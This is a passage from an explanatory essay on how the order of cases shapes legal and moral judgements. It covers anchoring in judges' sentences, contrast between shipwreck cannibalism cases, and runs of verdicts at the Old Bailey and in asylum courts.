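Imhoff and Nickolaus argue that these experiments differed from real trials in several ways. Journalists rarely telephone judges to suggest a sentence. Participants also usually had to say whether the number was too high or too low before choosing their own, which made them think about it harder than a judge would need to. In one of Englich's experiments, the anchoring effect disappeared when participants weren't asked that question.

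For their own experiment, they gave 475 German law students a fuller case file about a man who had killed his partner's lover with a bottle. The prosecution demanded either 12 years and 9 months or 8 years and 9 months, and the defence asked for either 6 years and 3 months or 2 years and 3 months. Half the students read the prosecution's demand first. Both demands influenced the sentences, but their order made no difference. The results best fitted a pattern in which some students followed the prosecution and others followed the defence, rather than everyone settling in between.

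Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that a pull toward a prosecutor's demand is not necessarily irrational, since prosecutors know something about sentencing and their demands carry information. A pull toward a dice roll is more troubling because the roll carries no information about sentencing.

Legal limits can also act as anchors, so a cap meant to keep awards down can raise them. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked newly elected judges in New York how much to award a man with lasting neck pain after a traffic accident. The median award was $250,000 among judges who learned that the law capped such awards at $750,000, and $100,000 among the others.

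In another of their experiments, 242 judges in Ohio set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm. The median award was $750,000 when the teacher gave no figure, $500,000 when he mentioned a television case in which a similar victim had received $150,000, and $1 million when the television award was $10 million. In the scenario, the judges had ruled his remark irrelevant. The evidence was stronger for the effect of the low figure than for that of the high one, which was not significant in some analyses. Some judges also read about three real awards for injuries of varying severity, which weakened the effect of the $10 million figure in one analysis but also raised awards generally.

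An earlier case can also act as an anchor. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes a 2016 experiment by Feldman and colleagues about a musician who had sampled 8% of someone else's music without permission. Participants first read a ruling that either a 1% sample never infringes copyright or a 50% sample always does, and this influenced whether they thought the 8% sample was an infringement. This is close to a case order effect, but participants read another court's decision instead of making the earlier decision themselves. A precedent is also a legitimate source of information about the law, even if a ruling on 1% or 50% doesn't determine whether an 8% sample infringes copyright.

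### Judges who sentenced two defendants

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie also tested case order directly. They asked three groups of judges to sentence two unrelated defendants, one for a minor violent crime and the other for manslaughter. About half the judges in each group sentenced the minor crime first. The researchers thought the first sentence might act as an anchor, or that contrast might make the minor crime look trivial after the manslaughter.

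The first group were newly appointed American military judges, whose minor case involved a 19-year-old serviceman who had pointed an unloaded pistol at a colleague over a debt. The minor case for the judges in Arizona and the Netherlands involved an office worker who had followed a colleague home, pushed him around and left him with a mild concussion. The table gives the average sentences in years, and the Dutch figures include suspended sentences.

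| Judges | Minor crime, first | Minor crime, second | Manslaughter, first | Manslaughter, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| Arizona | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Netherlands | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

Judges in all three groups gave the minor crime a longer sentence when it followed manslaughter. Among the Dutch judges, the sentence rose from less than two months to about nine months. Only the military judges gave manslaughter a clearly shorter sentence when it followed the minor crime, a difference of almost two years. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that anchoring prevailed, with no sign of contrast.

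The military judges provide the best evidence for this. Their two sentences moved in opposite directions, which a general drift toward harshness or leniency cannot explain. The Arizona result is more ambiguous, because those judges may have added three months to whatever they sentenced second. An extra three months would be clear in the sentence for the minor crime, but in a nine-year manslaughter sentence it would be too small to detect against the ordinary variation between judges.

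The minor crime was also a poor test of contrast in Arizona and the Netherlands, because the sentences there had little room to fall. Contrast should have made the assault look trivial after a killing and so shortened the sentence. But Arizona law sets a six-month minimum for this crime, and judges who sentenced it first averaged less than seven months. The Dutch judges averaged under two months. The military judges gave about 14 months when the threat came first, so their sentences could have fallen, but they still rose.

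These results concern the length of a sentence, which may not reflect how serious a crime seems. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that an anchor changes people's sense of the scale rather than their view of the case. A judge who has just imposed a one-year sentence might still think manslaughter is just as terrible but find eight years excessive. The judges did not rate seriousness separately, so the experiment cannot show whether their view of the crimes moved in the same direction as their sentences.

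### Contrast between criminal cases

By 1982, legal psychologists had reported contrast between cases in a pair of studies on whether someone can fairly serve on more than one jury. In the experiment, mock jurors who considered several cases in succession were less likely to convict in a case of moderate strength if they had started with strong prosecution cases than if they had started with weak ones. The usual assumption had been that jurors can reach each verdict independently.

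The researchers then examined archives of real jury verdicts and found a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the effect exists only in the laboratory. The archival evidence is weaker, however, because courts do not assign trials to jurors as a randomized experiment would. Jurors who have sat on strong cases may differ from other jurors, or go on to hear different kinds of trial.

Max Butterfield and Alexandra Bitter also found contrast in their 2019 grand-jury and parole experiments. They expected the effect to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. In the extracts that Palo Alto University reproduces, they say participants used recent cases to "anchor" their standards. The word is confusing because the effect is the opposite of ordinary anchoring. Weak cases lowered the standard, which made the next case look stronger.

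Butterfield and Bitter point out that prosecutors often choose the order in which a grand jury hears cases, and could use the effect to their advantage. Whether this would work is uncertain, because the study's participants judged hypothetical cases alone, while real grand jurors and parole board members discuss cases with one another. They also could not say how large the effect is compared with the effect of the evidence.

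Other legal research on contrast has had mixed results. In a 1996 experiment by Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, mock jurors were more likely to choose community service over jail when the options also included an inadequate form of community service. That contrast was between possible punishments for one defendant, not between two cases. Rachlinski and Jourden found no contrast effect in a 2003 study of death penalty decisions. From results like these, Rachlinski and colleagues concluded in 2015 that contrast was not robust in assessments of criminal cases. The grand-jury and parole experiments four years later weaken that conclusion but do not overturn it.

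### Ruling out a position effect

Of these experiments, only those that keep the target case in the same position can rule out a position effect.

| Experiment | What people judged | Same position? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | How bad the action was | No | Assimilation, mostly in Switch |
| Shield (Wiegmann and colleagues) | Whether to act | Yes | Assimilation |
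| Minor crime and manslaughter (Rachlinski and colleagues) | Length of sentence | No | Assimilation, mostly in the minor crime |
| Mock jury trials, 1982 | Guilt | Yes | Contrast |
| Grand jury (Palo Alto University) | Strength of evidence | Yes | Contrast |
| Parole (Palo Alto University) | Rehabilitation | Yes | Contrast |
| Shipwrecks (*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*) | Reasonableness and guilt | No | Contrast in the apprentice case |

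Both directions appear in experiments that hold the target case's position in the sequence constant, so neither results merely from judging a case later. The experiments that found contrast differ from the trolley experiments in more than their subject. Participants judged how well the evidence supported a conclusion, rather than whether an action was right. They also saw several strong or several weak cases before the target, while most trolley experiments used only one or two earlier dilemmas. Any of these differences might affect the direction.

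The shipwreck experiments have not yet passed this stricter test, because in both, the people who were harsher on the apprentice's killers were also judging their second case.

A third shipwreck story would help show whether contrast is responsible or people are simply harsher on whatever they judge second. Some jurors could first judge a crew that behaved worse than the apprentice's killers, perhaps one that killed a healthy passenger while there was still food. Others would first judge the captain case, and everyone would then judge the apprentice case. If contrast is responsible, the apprentice's killers should seem more reasonable after the worse crew than after the captain's crew. If the second explanation is right, it should make no difference which story came first.

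### Was the reversal new?

Troop and Lagnado call the direction of their shipwreck result "previously undiscovered", which seems fair for research on paired moral dilemmas. In the trolley experiments that Wiegmann and colleagues reviewed, whenever an earlier dilemma changed the rating of a later one, the later rating moved toward the earlier one. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* also lists several studies in which people approved of Switch less after judging Push. Someone who knew only this literature would have expected the apprentice case to receive more sympathy when it followed the captain case.

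The claim is too broad for legal judgement in general. More than 40 years earlier, mock jurors had shown contrast between criminal cases, and Butterfield and Bitter had found it again in 2019. Rachlinski and colleagues had also named contrast as a possible result before they asked judges to sentence two defendants.

Troop and Lagnado's contribution is narrower. The earlier legal experiments varied the strength of the evidence or how convincing a prisoner's application was. In the shipwreck cases, nobody disputes the facts, and the two stories are nearly identical until the crew decides who will die. Wiegmann and colleagues expected such similarity to strengthen the pull between cases, yet the judgements moved apart.

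## Why would the second case be judged more harshly?

No experiment has settled this. The captain case may have made jurors harsher on the apprentice's killers by drawing their attention to the lottery, by giving them a milder killing to compare with, or by requiring a verdict that then affected the next one. Jurors may also be harsher on whichever case they judge second, which would explain much of the data. The most popular explanation of order effects in moral dilemmas, a wish to be consistent, predicts the opposite of what happened.

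### The wish to be consistent

Someone who decides two similar cases differently can look biased, careless or ignorant, so people have a reason to make their second answer agree with their first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* illustrates this with the trolley dilemmas. In both Switch and Fat Man, sacrificing one person would save five, so the same principle seems to apply to both. Someone who has just refused to push the man in Fat Man may therefore feel bound to refuse to divert the trolley in Switch.

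If this is the explanation, each case in a pair should move toward the other. The multiple sclerosis case moved toward the depression case, but not the reverse. Troop and Lagnado suggest that people have little room to adjust their judgments of some cases because those cases have a narrow "zone of reasonableness", a phrase borrowed from the American judge Richard Posner.

In both shipwreck experiments, judgements of the apprentice case moved away from judgements of the captain case. A narrow zone can explain why a judgement doesn't change, but not why it moves in that direction. A wish to give matching answers therefore cannot be the main influence in these experiments.

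People can also be consistent in their reasons rather than their verdicts. A juror who acquits the captain's killers because they drew lots should feel pressure to convict the apprentice's killers, who drew none. A juror who acquits because starvation excuses almost anything should feel pressure to acquit again. This version of the theory predicts contrast among the first kind of juror and assimilation among the second. Researchers could test it using the participants' written reasons.

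### Noticing the lottery

According to the salience explanation, the first case draws attention to a consideration that people would otherwise miss in the second. A juror who reads only the apprentice case may think about the crew's hunger and their distance from land without asking how they should have chosen a victim. If she reads the captain case first, she learns of a fairer method that doesn't automatically select the weakest person aboard.

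Under this explanation, a judgement can move in either direction, depending on what people notice, and the order can affect only one case in a pair. The captain case already contains the lottery, so reading the apprentice case first adds little to it.

This account could also explain the organ donation cases. Troop and Lagnado suggest that the depression case might make people ask whether treatment could relieve the patient's symptoms, or whether granting one request would encourage requests made for more trivial reasons. Both worries also apply to the patient with multiple sclerosis, so his application loses support.

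The explanation is weak in that it can fit almost any result after the fact, but it does make one testable prediction. If jurors grow harsher because they have noticed the lottery, other ways of making them notice it should have the same effect. Troop and Lagnado tested this prediction using three other ways of drawing attention to the lottery.

In the second shipwreck experiment, 100 people judged only the apprentice case but also read closing speeches. The prosecutor argued that the killers had acted unreasonably because there were fairer ways to choose, such as drawing lots. Troop and Lagnado kept the wording plain to test the effect of the information rather than the prosecutor's eloquence.

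Of these participants, 75 convicted and 25 acquitted. Among people who judged the case without the speeches, 72 convicted and 30 acquitted. The speeches lowered the mean rating by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 0.71 to a rise of 0.17. Judging the captain case first had lowered it by 0.74 points and raised convictions to 92%. The gap between 92% and 75% is too large to attribute to chance (the interval is roughly 7 to 27 percentage points), so the prosecutor's argument clearly had a smaller effect than the captain case.

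Troop and Lagnado reasoned that a group might think of a lottery even if most of its members would not have done so alone. They gave the apprentice case to 114 psychology students at University College London. Twenty-nine judged it alone in silence, while the other 85 discussed it in groups of four to six, agreed on a verdict and then each gave their own.

The conviction rate was 72% in both conditions. Students who had discussed the case rated the killing slightly *more* reasonable (3.81 versus 3.55), though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.45).

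However, only 29 people judged alone, so the margin of error on the difference in convictions is about 19 points either way, and it is wider still if we account for group members influencing each other. An effect as large as the one in the captain case could have gone undetected. Nobody recorded the discussions, so it is unclear how many groups thought of a lottery, or whether those groups also thought of arguments for acquittal.

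The groups strongly influenced their members. Of the 64 students whose groups convicted, 57 also convicted individually, and of the 21 whose groups acquitted, 17 acquitted individually. The students may have been persuaded, or they may have wanted to stand by a verdict they had just agreed to. Either process would pull some groups toward conviction and others toward acquittal, leaving the overall conviction rate unchanged.

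For their last experiment, Troop and Lagnado made the prosecutor's speech more memorable by adding a true story. In 1820 a sperm whale sank the whaleship *Essex* about 2,500 miles off the coast of South America. After two months in small boats, the men with Captain Pollard had eaten those who had died, and they drew lots to decide whom to kill. The lot fell on Owen Coffin, the captain's 17-year-old cousin. Pollard offered to protect him, but Coffin refused, and the crew drew lots again to decide who would kill him.

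Half of the 200 participants read a speech that told this story, and the other half read a neutral one. Afterwards, everyone said what the accused could have done differently. In the *Essex* group, 37% mentioned a lottery or some other fair way of deciding, compared with 9% of the others. But the *Essex* group convicted only slightly more often (68% against 63%), and the mean ratings were almost identical (3.03 and 3.09).

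### Why these tests do not rule out salience

Troop and Lagnado conclude that the *Essex* experiment provides little support for the salience explanation. That is fair, but the experiment is also weak evidence against it, because most people who read the story didn't mention a fairer method when asked.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that jurors become harsher only if they notice a fairer method, and that everyone who judges the captain case notices one. The captain case would then raise awareness from 9% to 100%, or by 91 points. It raised convictions by 16 points across the two shipwreck experiments. The *Essex* story raised awareness by 28 points, less than a third as much, so it should have raised convictions by about 5 points, which is the difference Troop and Lagnado found.

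The close match is partly luck, since the interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 18. The 37% may also be too low, because someone could remember the lottery and still answer that the crew should have waited longer. If most readers did notice the lottery, the small effect on their verdicts is stronger evidence against salience.

The *Essex* was also an awkward choice of story. Troop and Lagnado suspected that jurors were reacting to the unfairness of killing the weakest person aboard, but the *Essex* lottery killed a 17-year-old. In the captain case, the lottery picks the most senior man, who accepts the result. A juror who cares about rank might learn much more from the captain case than from the *Essex*.

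Jurors may have noticed something other than the lottery, such as the captain's consent. The prosecutor in the second shipwreck experiment mentioned only the method of selection. Jurors may also discount an argument from someone whose job is to secure a conviction more than they discount a comparison they have drawn themselves.

In all three tests, participants judged only one case. The tests would therefore not have reproduced the captain case's effect if it arose because people compared the two crews, had already committed themselves to a verdict, or were harsher on a second case of any kind. Their failure to reproduce it slightly supports each of these three explanations.

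### Comparison with a milder killing

People usually judge how bad something is by comparing it with something else. After the captain case, jurors have a recent example of starving sailors behaving relatively well, so the apprentice's killers may look worse by comparison.

Thomas Mussweiler, one of the psychologists behind the courtroom anchoring experiments, proposed an account of comparison called selective accessibility. In this account, people first form a quick impression of whether the thing they are judging resembles the standard they are comparing it with. If it seems similar, they look for more similarities, which then come to mind easily and move their judgement toward the standard. If it seems different, they look for differences, and their judgement moves away from the standard.

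Schwarz and Bless's theory leads to a similar prediction. In their theory, context can shape either how people picture the thing they are judging or the standard they judge it by. If the captain case helps jurors imagine how desperate shipwrecked sailors become, they should feel more sympathy for the apprentice's killers. If they use it as an example of how such sailors ought to behave, they should feel less.

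Psychologist Robin Kramer describes some evidence for the role of similarity in PsyPost's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* (2017). The second of two successive gymnasts received a score closer to the first's when researchers told participants that the two had the same nationality, and further from it when they said the nationalities differed. Kramer found the latter effect, called contrast, in Olympic synchronized diving, and suggests that judges who spend the day looking for tiny differences between two partners may also look for differences between one pair and the next.

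The shipwreck cases fit poorly with the simplest version of this idea, since judgments of two such similar stories should move closer together. The identical background might make the remaining difference stand out, but the two organ donation cases are just as alike, and there the judgment that shifted moved toward the other one.

### The range-frequency rule

Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned the idea of comparison into a formula. In Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, a judgement is a compromise between two ways of placing an item among the others that a person has in mind:

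J = wR + (1 − w)F

R, the range value, is the item's position between the lowest and highest items, from 0 to 1. F, the frequency value, is its relative rank, also from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how much each counts, and they count equally when w is 0.5.

*Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) calculates F by ranking the items from lowest to highest, subtracting 1 from the item's rank, and dividing by the number of items minus 1. If a judge sees five crimes with severities of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the crime of severity 60 is 50 points above the lowest and the full range is 80 points, so R is 50/80, or 0.625. The crime ranks fourth of five, so F is 3/4, or 0.75. With w at 0.5, its judged severity is the average of R and F, about 0.69.

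Now suppose the five crimes have severities of 10, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The lowest and highest haven't changed, so R is still 0.625. But the crime of severity 60 is now the second lowest, so F falls to 1/4 and its judged severity drops to 0.44. On a seven-point scale, the rating for the same crime falls from about 5.1 to 3.6.

This pattern is well established outside the law. Parducci compared ratings from experiments on the sizes of squares, the sweetness of drinks, winnings in a card game and several other things. In all ten comparisons, people rated an item near the middle of the range lower when most of the other items were high. The difference ranged from 11% to 42% of the scale.

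Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the range-frequency rule against five other theories by asking people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, given what others earned for the same work. The ratings depended on both a salary's rank and the highest and lowest salaries in the range, and only the range-frequency rule accounted for all the results.

Rank also affects judgements of crime and punishment. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* (Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown, 2013), participants judged the same prison sentence to be about four times stricter when it was the second longest in a set than when it was the fifth longest. According to the legal theory in *Relative judgments*, judges likewise rank each case against the rest of their caseload and treat it more severely when the other cases are mild.

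A shift in standards can change what people count as wrong as well as how they rate it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that as unethical requests became rarer, participants began to see innocuous ones as unethical. According to *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, such effects persist even when people have instructions or incentives to resist them, though some findings suggest that they depend on the social context.

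### Applying the rule to two shipwrecks

The range-frequency rule works best when people have seen many items, but the mock jurors had seen only one earlier case. If they compared the apprentice's killing only with the captain's, it would be both the worst and the highest-ranking killing they knew. The rule would then give it the maximum severity of 1, but the jurors judged it far less harshly than that.

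Most jurors have heard of other killings. Birnbaum and Rouvere call the examples that people bring with them "residual context." They describe an older experiment on what counts as middle age. Children of about 10 put it at 36 on average, college students at 41, and people in their seventies at 49.

Suppose a juror thinks of four other killings, with severities of 20, 80, 90 and 100, and puts the apprentice's killing at 60. It lies halfway along the range and is the second least severe of the five, which gives it a judged severity of 0.375. If she has just judged the captain's killing, at 40, the apprentice's killing becomes the third least severe of six, and its judged severity rises to 0.45, an increase of 7.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

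The judged severity of the captain's killing changes less. If the juror has the same four killings in mind, it falls 2.5 points, from 0.25 before the juror hears about the apprentice to 0.225 afterwards. The rule can therefore explain why one case in a pair shifts more than the other. If a juror mostly has worse killings in mind, adding a mild one raises the rank of the next case a good deal, but adding another bad one hardly lowers it.

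The rule is worse at explaining the direction of the change in the captain case. The captain's killing should look better after the apprentice's, but in the first shipwreck experiment its mean rating fell by 5 points. That fall could be due to chance, so a small rise is still possible. The organ donation cases are a more serious problem for the rule. The request from the patient with multiple sclerosis should have looked more acceptable after the depression case, but its rating fell by more than 14 points.

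Changes in how people use the rating scale could also explain part of the effect, but not all of it. Someone who has given the captain's crew a 4 may give the apprentice's killers a lower number to show that they behaved worse, even if her opinion of the killers has not changed. But convictions in the second shipwreck experiment rose too, and a verdict is a choice between guilty and not guilty rather than a rating on a scale.

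### Having to give a verdict

Having to judge the captain's crew may matter more than reading about them. The evidence comes from Wojciechowski and colleagues' experiment on Polish criminal cases, in which rating the first half of a case made people's final ratings more extreme in the direction of the second half. The researchers call this the Evaluation Bias.

One of the researchers, Emmanuel Pothos, had derived the effect from quantum probability with Lee White and Jerome Busemeyer. Quantum probability uses quantum mechanics' rules for calculating probabilities but implies nothing about physics in the brain. In a quantum model, an undecided person who has to answer moves fully to the answer she gives, whereas in ordinary probability theory stating an opinion need not change it.

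We can picture a reader's opinion as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with "innocent" pointing right (0 degrees) and "guilty" pointing straight up (90 degrees). The probability that she answers "innocent" is then the squared cosine of the arrow's angle from "innocent". For example, the incriminating half of a case might swing the arrow to 110 degrees, just past "guilty", and the exonerating half might swing it back by 50, to 60 degrees.

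If a reader gives no answer halfway through, her arrow ends at 60 degrees and she has a 25% chance of answering "innocent". If she has to answer halfway through and says "guilty", her arrow jumps to 90 degrees. The same 50-degree swing then takes it to 40 degrees, so her earlier "guilty" answer has raised her chance of finally answering "innocent" to 59%.

The prediction depends on where the arrow stops. If the incriminating half had moved it only to 70 degrees, short of "guilty", the silent reader would have an 88% chance of answering "innocent", and the reader who said "guilty" would still have a 59% chance of doing so. Researchers need further assumptions to turn this sketch into a full model. A more ordinary explanation is that giving an answer makes the first half of the case a clearer standard for judging the second.

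The evidence for the bias itself is reasonable but not overwhelming. The main experiment found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004). Wojciechowski and colleagues then tested psychology students in two sessions three weeks apart, using the same cases with small changes such as different names. The bias appeared in the first session but not in the second, when many students recognised the cases.

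In the shipwreck cases, this idea would mean that acquitting the captain's killers made jurors harsher on the apprentice's killers. But the evidence for it concerns two halves of a single case rather than two separate cases. Also, everyone in the shipwreck experiments who read the captain case also judged it, so the experiments can't separate the effect of judging that case from the effect of reading it.

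The two cases also weren't opposites for everyone. In the second shipwreck experiment, 98 people judged the captain case first, and 42 of them convicted his killers, so those 42 had no lenient verdict to react against. The organ donation cases don't fit the explanation well either. Refusing the patient with depression should have made people more favourable to the patient with multiple sclerosis, but it made them less favourable.

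### Harsher on whatever comes second

In the two experiments that used both orders, all four cases got lower ratings when judged second, so a general increase in harshness could explain much of the data.

Troop and Lagnado don't try to separate the effect of being judged second from the influence of one case on the other, but their published means allow a rough estimate. It assumes that being judged second changes every rating by the same amount, and that the two cases in a pair also pull each other's ratings closer or push them apart by equal amounts. The position effect is then the average of the two cases' changes in rating, and the remainder is the influence of one case on the other.

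| Case | Change when second | Average for the pair | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | −14.5 | about −10 | about 4 points toward the depression case |
| Depression | −5.6 | about −10 | about 4 points toward the multiple sclerosis case |
| Apprentice | −15.3 | about −10 | about 5 points away from the captain case |
| Captain | −4.9 | about −10 | about 5 points away from the apprentice case |

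On these assumptions, people were about 10 points harsher on the second case in both experiments. Ratings of the organ donation cases also moved toward each other by about 4 points (assimilation), and ratings of the shipwreck cases moved apart by about 5 (contrast). The difference between the two experiments is therefore much smaller than it first appeared.

The two experiments look even more alike in the gap between each pair of ratings. People who started with the more sympathetic case rated the two patients 31 points apart, while the others rated them 11 points apart. For the two crews, the gaps were 33 and 13 points. Judging the second case more harshly, whichever case it is, would produce this pattern by itself, because it widens the gap when the worse case comes second and narrows it when the better one does.

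The published means aren't enough to tell whether the remainders differ from zero, because each participant rated both cases and the article doesn't report how strongly the two ratings were correlated. Estimating the remainder means adding up each person's two ratings and comparing the totals between the two orders. If one group happens to contain more lenient people, its totals will be higher regardless of order. The common fall depends on the difference between each person's two ratings, so general leniency cancels out.

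If the two ratings were unrelated, the margin of error in each experiment would be about 6 points, which is larger than either remainder but well below the common fall. The ratings were probably related, since jurors gave both crews the same verdict more often than expected by chance, and that would make the remainders even less certain and the common fall more certain. The best-supported result of these two experiments may therefore be that people judged more harshly the second time.

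This split assumes that position affects both cases equally, which may not be true. The small falls for the captain and depression cases could be due to chance, and the other two cases may have shifted for reasons specific to them. The published means fit that explanation about as well.

It is also unclear why people would become harsher. People unsure how to use the scale might give the first defendants the benefit of the doubt and judge more freely after some practice. A second account of cannibalism might also disgust people more than the first. But legal decisions in longer sequences have grown more lenient, so practice does not always make people harsher.

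The second shipwreck experiment doesn't help separate these explanations, because nobody in it judged an unrelated case before the apprentice case. A fall of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 corresponds to about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A position effect of that size could account for most or even all of the 0.74-point fall after the captain case.

### An experiment that would decide

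To separate these explanations, researchers would need four groups of jurors, all of whom judge the apprentice case. Before doing so, one group would judge the captain case, another would read it without judging it, and a third would judge an unrelated crime, such as a burglary that most people find neither shocking nor sympathetic. The fourth group would judge only the apprentice case.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the apprentice's killers, compared with the group that judged them alone.

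| Explanation | After judging the captain case | After only reading the captain case | After judging an unrelated crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience of the lottery | harsher | harsher | no change |
| Comparison with a milder killing | harsher | harsher | little change |
| Having to give a verdict on an opposite case | harsher | little change | little change |
| Position effect | harsher | little change | harsher |

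Salience and comparison predict much the same results. To tell them apart, researchers could add a less blameworthy killing that involves no lottery or other fair procedure, such as one in which a dying sailor asks his shipmates to kill him. This case should also make the apprentice's killers look worse if jurors are comparing cases, but not if the effect depends on the lottery.

If the captain case adds only 5 points to a general shift toward harsher judgments, the experiment would need more than 500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, about five times as many as Troop and Lagnado had. But running it online and paying each person less than a pound would keep it fairly cheap.

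### What seems to set the direction

Similarity is the factor with the most theory behind it. The gymnast experiment suggests that it encourages assimilation, and Wiegmann and colleagues expected it to strengthen the influence of one moral dilemma on another. But the effect seems to depend on whether people look for similarities or differences, and the amount of shared text is a poor guide to that. The two patients differ in why they want to die. The two crews differ in how they chose their victim, which is something the defendants could have done better, so this difference may be more likely to turn one case into a standard for the other. This is a guess, since there is only one pair of each kind.

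An extreme first case should encourage contrast because it stretches the range. In the worked example, replacing the crime of severity 90 with one of 110 lowers the judged severity of the crime of severity 60 from 0.69 to 0.63. Parducci makes the same point about a card game, where adding a rare large prize can make people less satisfied with their winnings overall. But judges gave a minor offender more prison time after sentencing a killer, which suggests that extremity matters less when people must choose a number of years.

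Timing may matter too. In PsyPost, Kramer suggests that presentations lasting a fraction of a second favour assimilation, while longer viewing favours contrast. He adds that a longer gap between items can weaken or remove either effect. Timing cannot explain why judgments of the crews moved apart and those of the patients moved together, since participants read the cases in both pairs at their own pace, one straight after the other. The gap between cases is more relevant to actual jurors, who may wait weeks or years for a second trial.

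The kind of answer people give probably matters too. A judge choosing a prison sentence has no natural upper limit, so the last number she used is a convenient starting point. A scale that runs from "completely unreasonable" to "completely reasonable" has fixed ends, and people can use it to record that one crew behaved worse than another. This would fit the assimilation in sentencing and the contrast in judgements of evidence. But people gave much the same kind of answer in the organ donation and shipwreck cases, a verdict and a rating from 0 to 100, so the kind of answer cannot explain why those two pairs differed. If the real remainders are close to zero, there may be no difference to explain.

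## Do real juries and judges show these effects?

Real juries and judges do show order effects, but in both directions. Juries in eighteenth-century London were more likely to convict just after a conviction, whereas American asylum judges have been slightly less likely to grant a claim just after granting one. Studies of prison sentences also disagree about the direction. Judges in Chicago gave longer sentences after sentencing a murderer, while in Pennsylvania, judges who had started out with mild cases gave longer sentences.

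### Reading an order effect from court records

Researchers cannot have a court hear the same two cases in both orders, so economists take long runs of decisions and test whether each one helps predict the next. If cases arrive in an order unrelated to their merits, and a judge decides each one on its merits, her last decision should not help predict her next. A statistical link between successive decisions is called autocorrelation. It is positive if similar decisions tend to follow each other and negative if decisions tend to alternate. Assimilation would make it positive and contrast would make it negative, but several other things could also produce either result.

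Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, write the basic test as an equation:

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁ × Y(t − 1) + controls + error

Y is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if not. The key number, b₁, measures how much more likely a favourable decision is when the previous one was favourable. The controls account for the features of the current case and how lenient the judge is in general.

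That last control is essential, because differences between judges can produce a large positive b₁ on their own. In one four-year period in New York, two asylum judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and three others granted more than 80%. Suppose two judges hear equally many claims, and one grants a random 10% of them while the other grants a random 80%. In their pooled records, the next claim succeeds 72% of the time after a grant and 23% of the time after a denial, although no decision has influenced another. This happens because a judge who has just granted a claim is probably the lenient one.

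The obvious remedy is to compare each judge only with his or her own average, using what economists call fixed effects, but this biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If a judge grants two of four claims in random order, a grant is followed by another grant only one time in three, because only one of the other three cases is a grant. A denial is followed by a grant two times in three. The bias shrinks as the number of decisions per judge grows, and with 42 decisions it is only about 2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid it by controlling for each judge's grant rate in all cases except the current one.

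A harder problem is that cases may not arrive in random order. If a clerk lists similar thefts together, or a war brings many refugees with strong claims at once, neighbouring cases will tend to have the same outcome even if earlier cases don't influence the judge. This clustering usually makes the autocorrelation positive, so it is a more likely explanation for decisions that repeat than for decisions that alternate.

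### Runs of convictions at the Old Bailey

*Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) uses the published proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, to study more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries between 1751 and 1808. The average jury heard 42 trials in a row within a few days and had to reach each verdict unanimously. Most of the trials were for property crimes, and 43% were for capital offences, which then included pickpocketing.

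Juries convicted 69% of defendants tried just after a conviction and 59% of those tried just after an acquittal. The gap was similar for men and women, and for capital and non-capital cases.

Part of this gap must arise because some juries are sterner than others. Microeconomic Insights' *Jury verdicts*, a later summary by the same researchers, explains that they estimated the effect with and without fixed effects for each jury, treating the results as lower and upper bounds. A conviction raised the chance of another by between 6.7% and 14.1%. These figures seem to be relative to the usual conviction rate, since a rise of 14.1 percentage points would exceed the raw gap of 10. As 63% of trials ended in conviction, they amount to roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. The fixed effects distort the lower bound, so the true figure may be nearer 6 or 7 points.

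These findings assume that the order of the trials was recorded accurately and was close to random. Bindler and Hjalmarsson checked the published order against the court's own books. They then compared the streaks of similar cases in each jury's list with those in randomly ordered lists. For the vast majority of juries, cases were no more clustered by type of offence, defendant's sex or possibility of a death sentence than they would be by chance. They also doubt that an eighteenth-century court knew enough about upcoming trials to sort them in any other way.

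This is good evidence, but it covers only the features in the data. If the clerk listed two thefts by the same gang one after the other, and one reliable witness testified in both, the verdicts would probably match without either affecting the other. In the Old Bailey data, verdicts were linked mainly to the trial immediately before, and mainly when the two cases were similar. Assimilation should produce this pattern, but so should any clustering that the tests missed.

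A jury's mood could also affect several verdicts in a row, for instance if the courtroom was hot. Bindler and Hjalmarsson think this less likely, because the link between verdicts remains when they control for how far the session had progressed, and because only the most recent verdict matters, whereas a bad mood would probably outlast one short trial. They give more weight to the idea that a particular case could briefly upset a jury. After a capital trial, juries were more likely to convict the next defendant of a lesser offence, beyond the effect of the previous verdict.

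*Path Dependency in Jury Decision-Making* (2019), the full version of the study, suggests that juries may have wanted to be consistent with their own earlier verdicts. This may explain the verdicts at the Old Bailey, where the same twelve men had to announce one after another in public. It does not explain the apprentice case, where mock jurors' judgements moved away from the earlier case. It also cannot hold for all juries, since the 1982 study of jury archives found contrast.

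### Asylum judges and the gambler's fallacy

Chen and colleagues found that decisions tended to alternate in American asylum courts, where judges decide whether people who fear persecution abroad may stay in the United States. A hearing typically lasts several hours, and the average judge hears about two asylum cases a day. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges take them roughly in the order they came in. The researchers analysed 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013, and the judges granted 29% of the claims.

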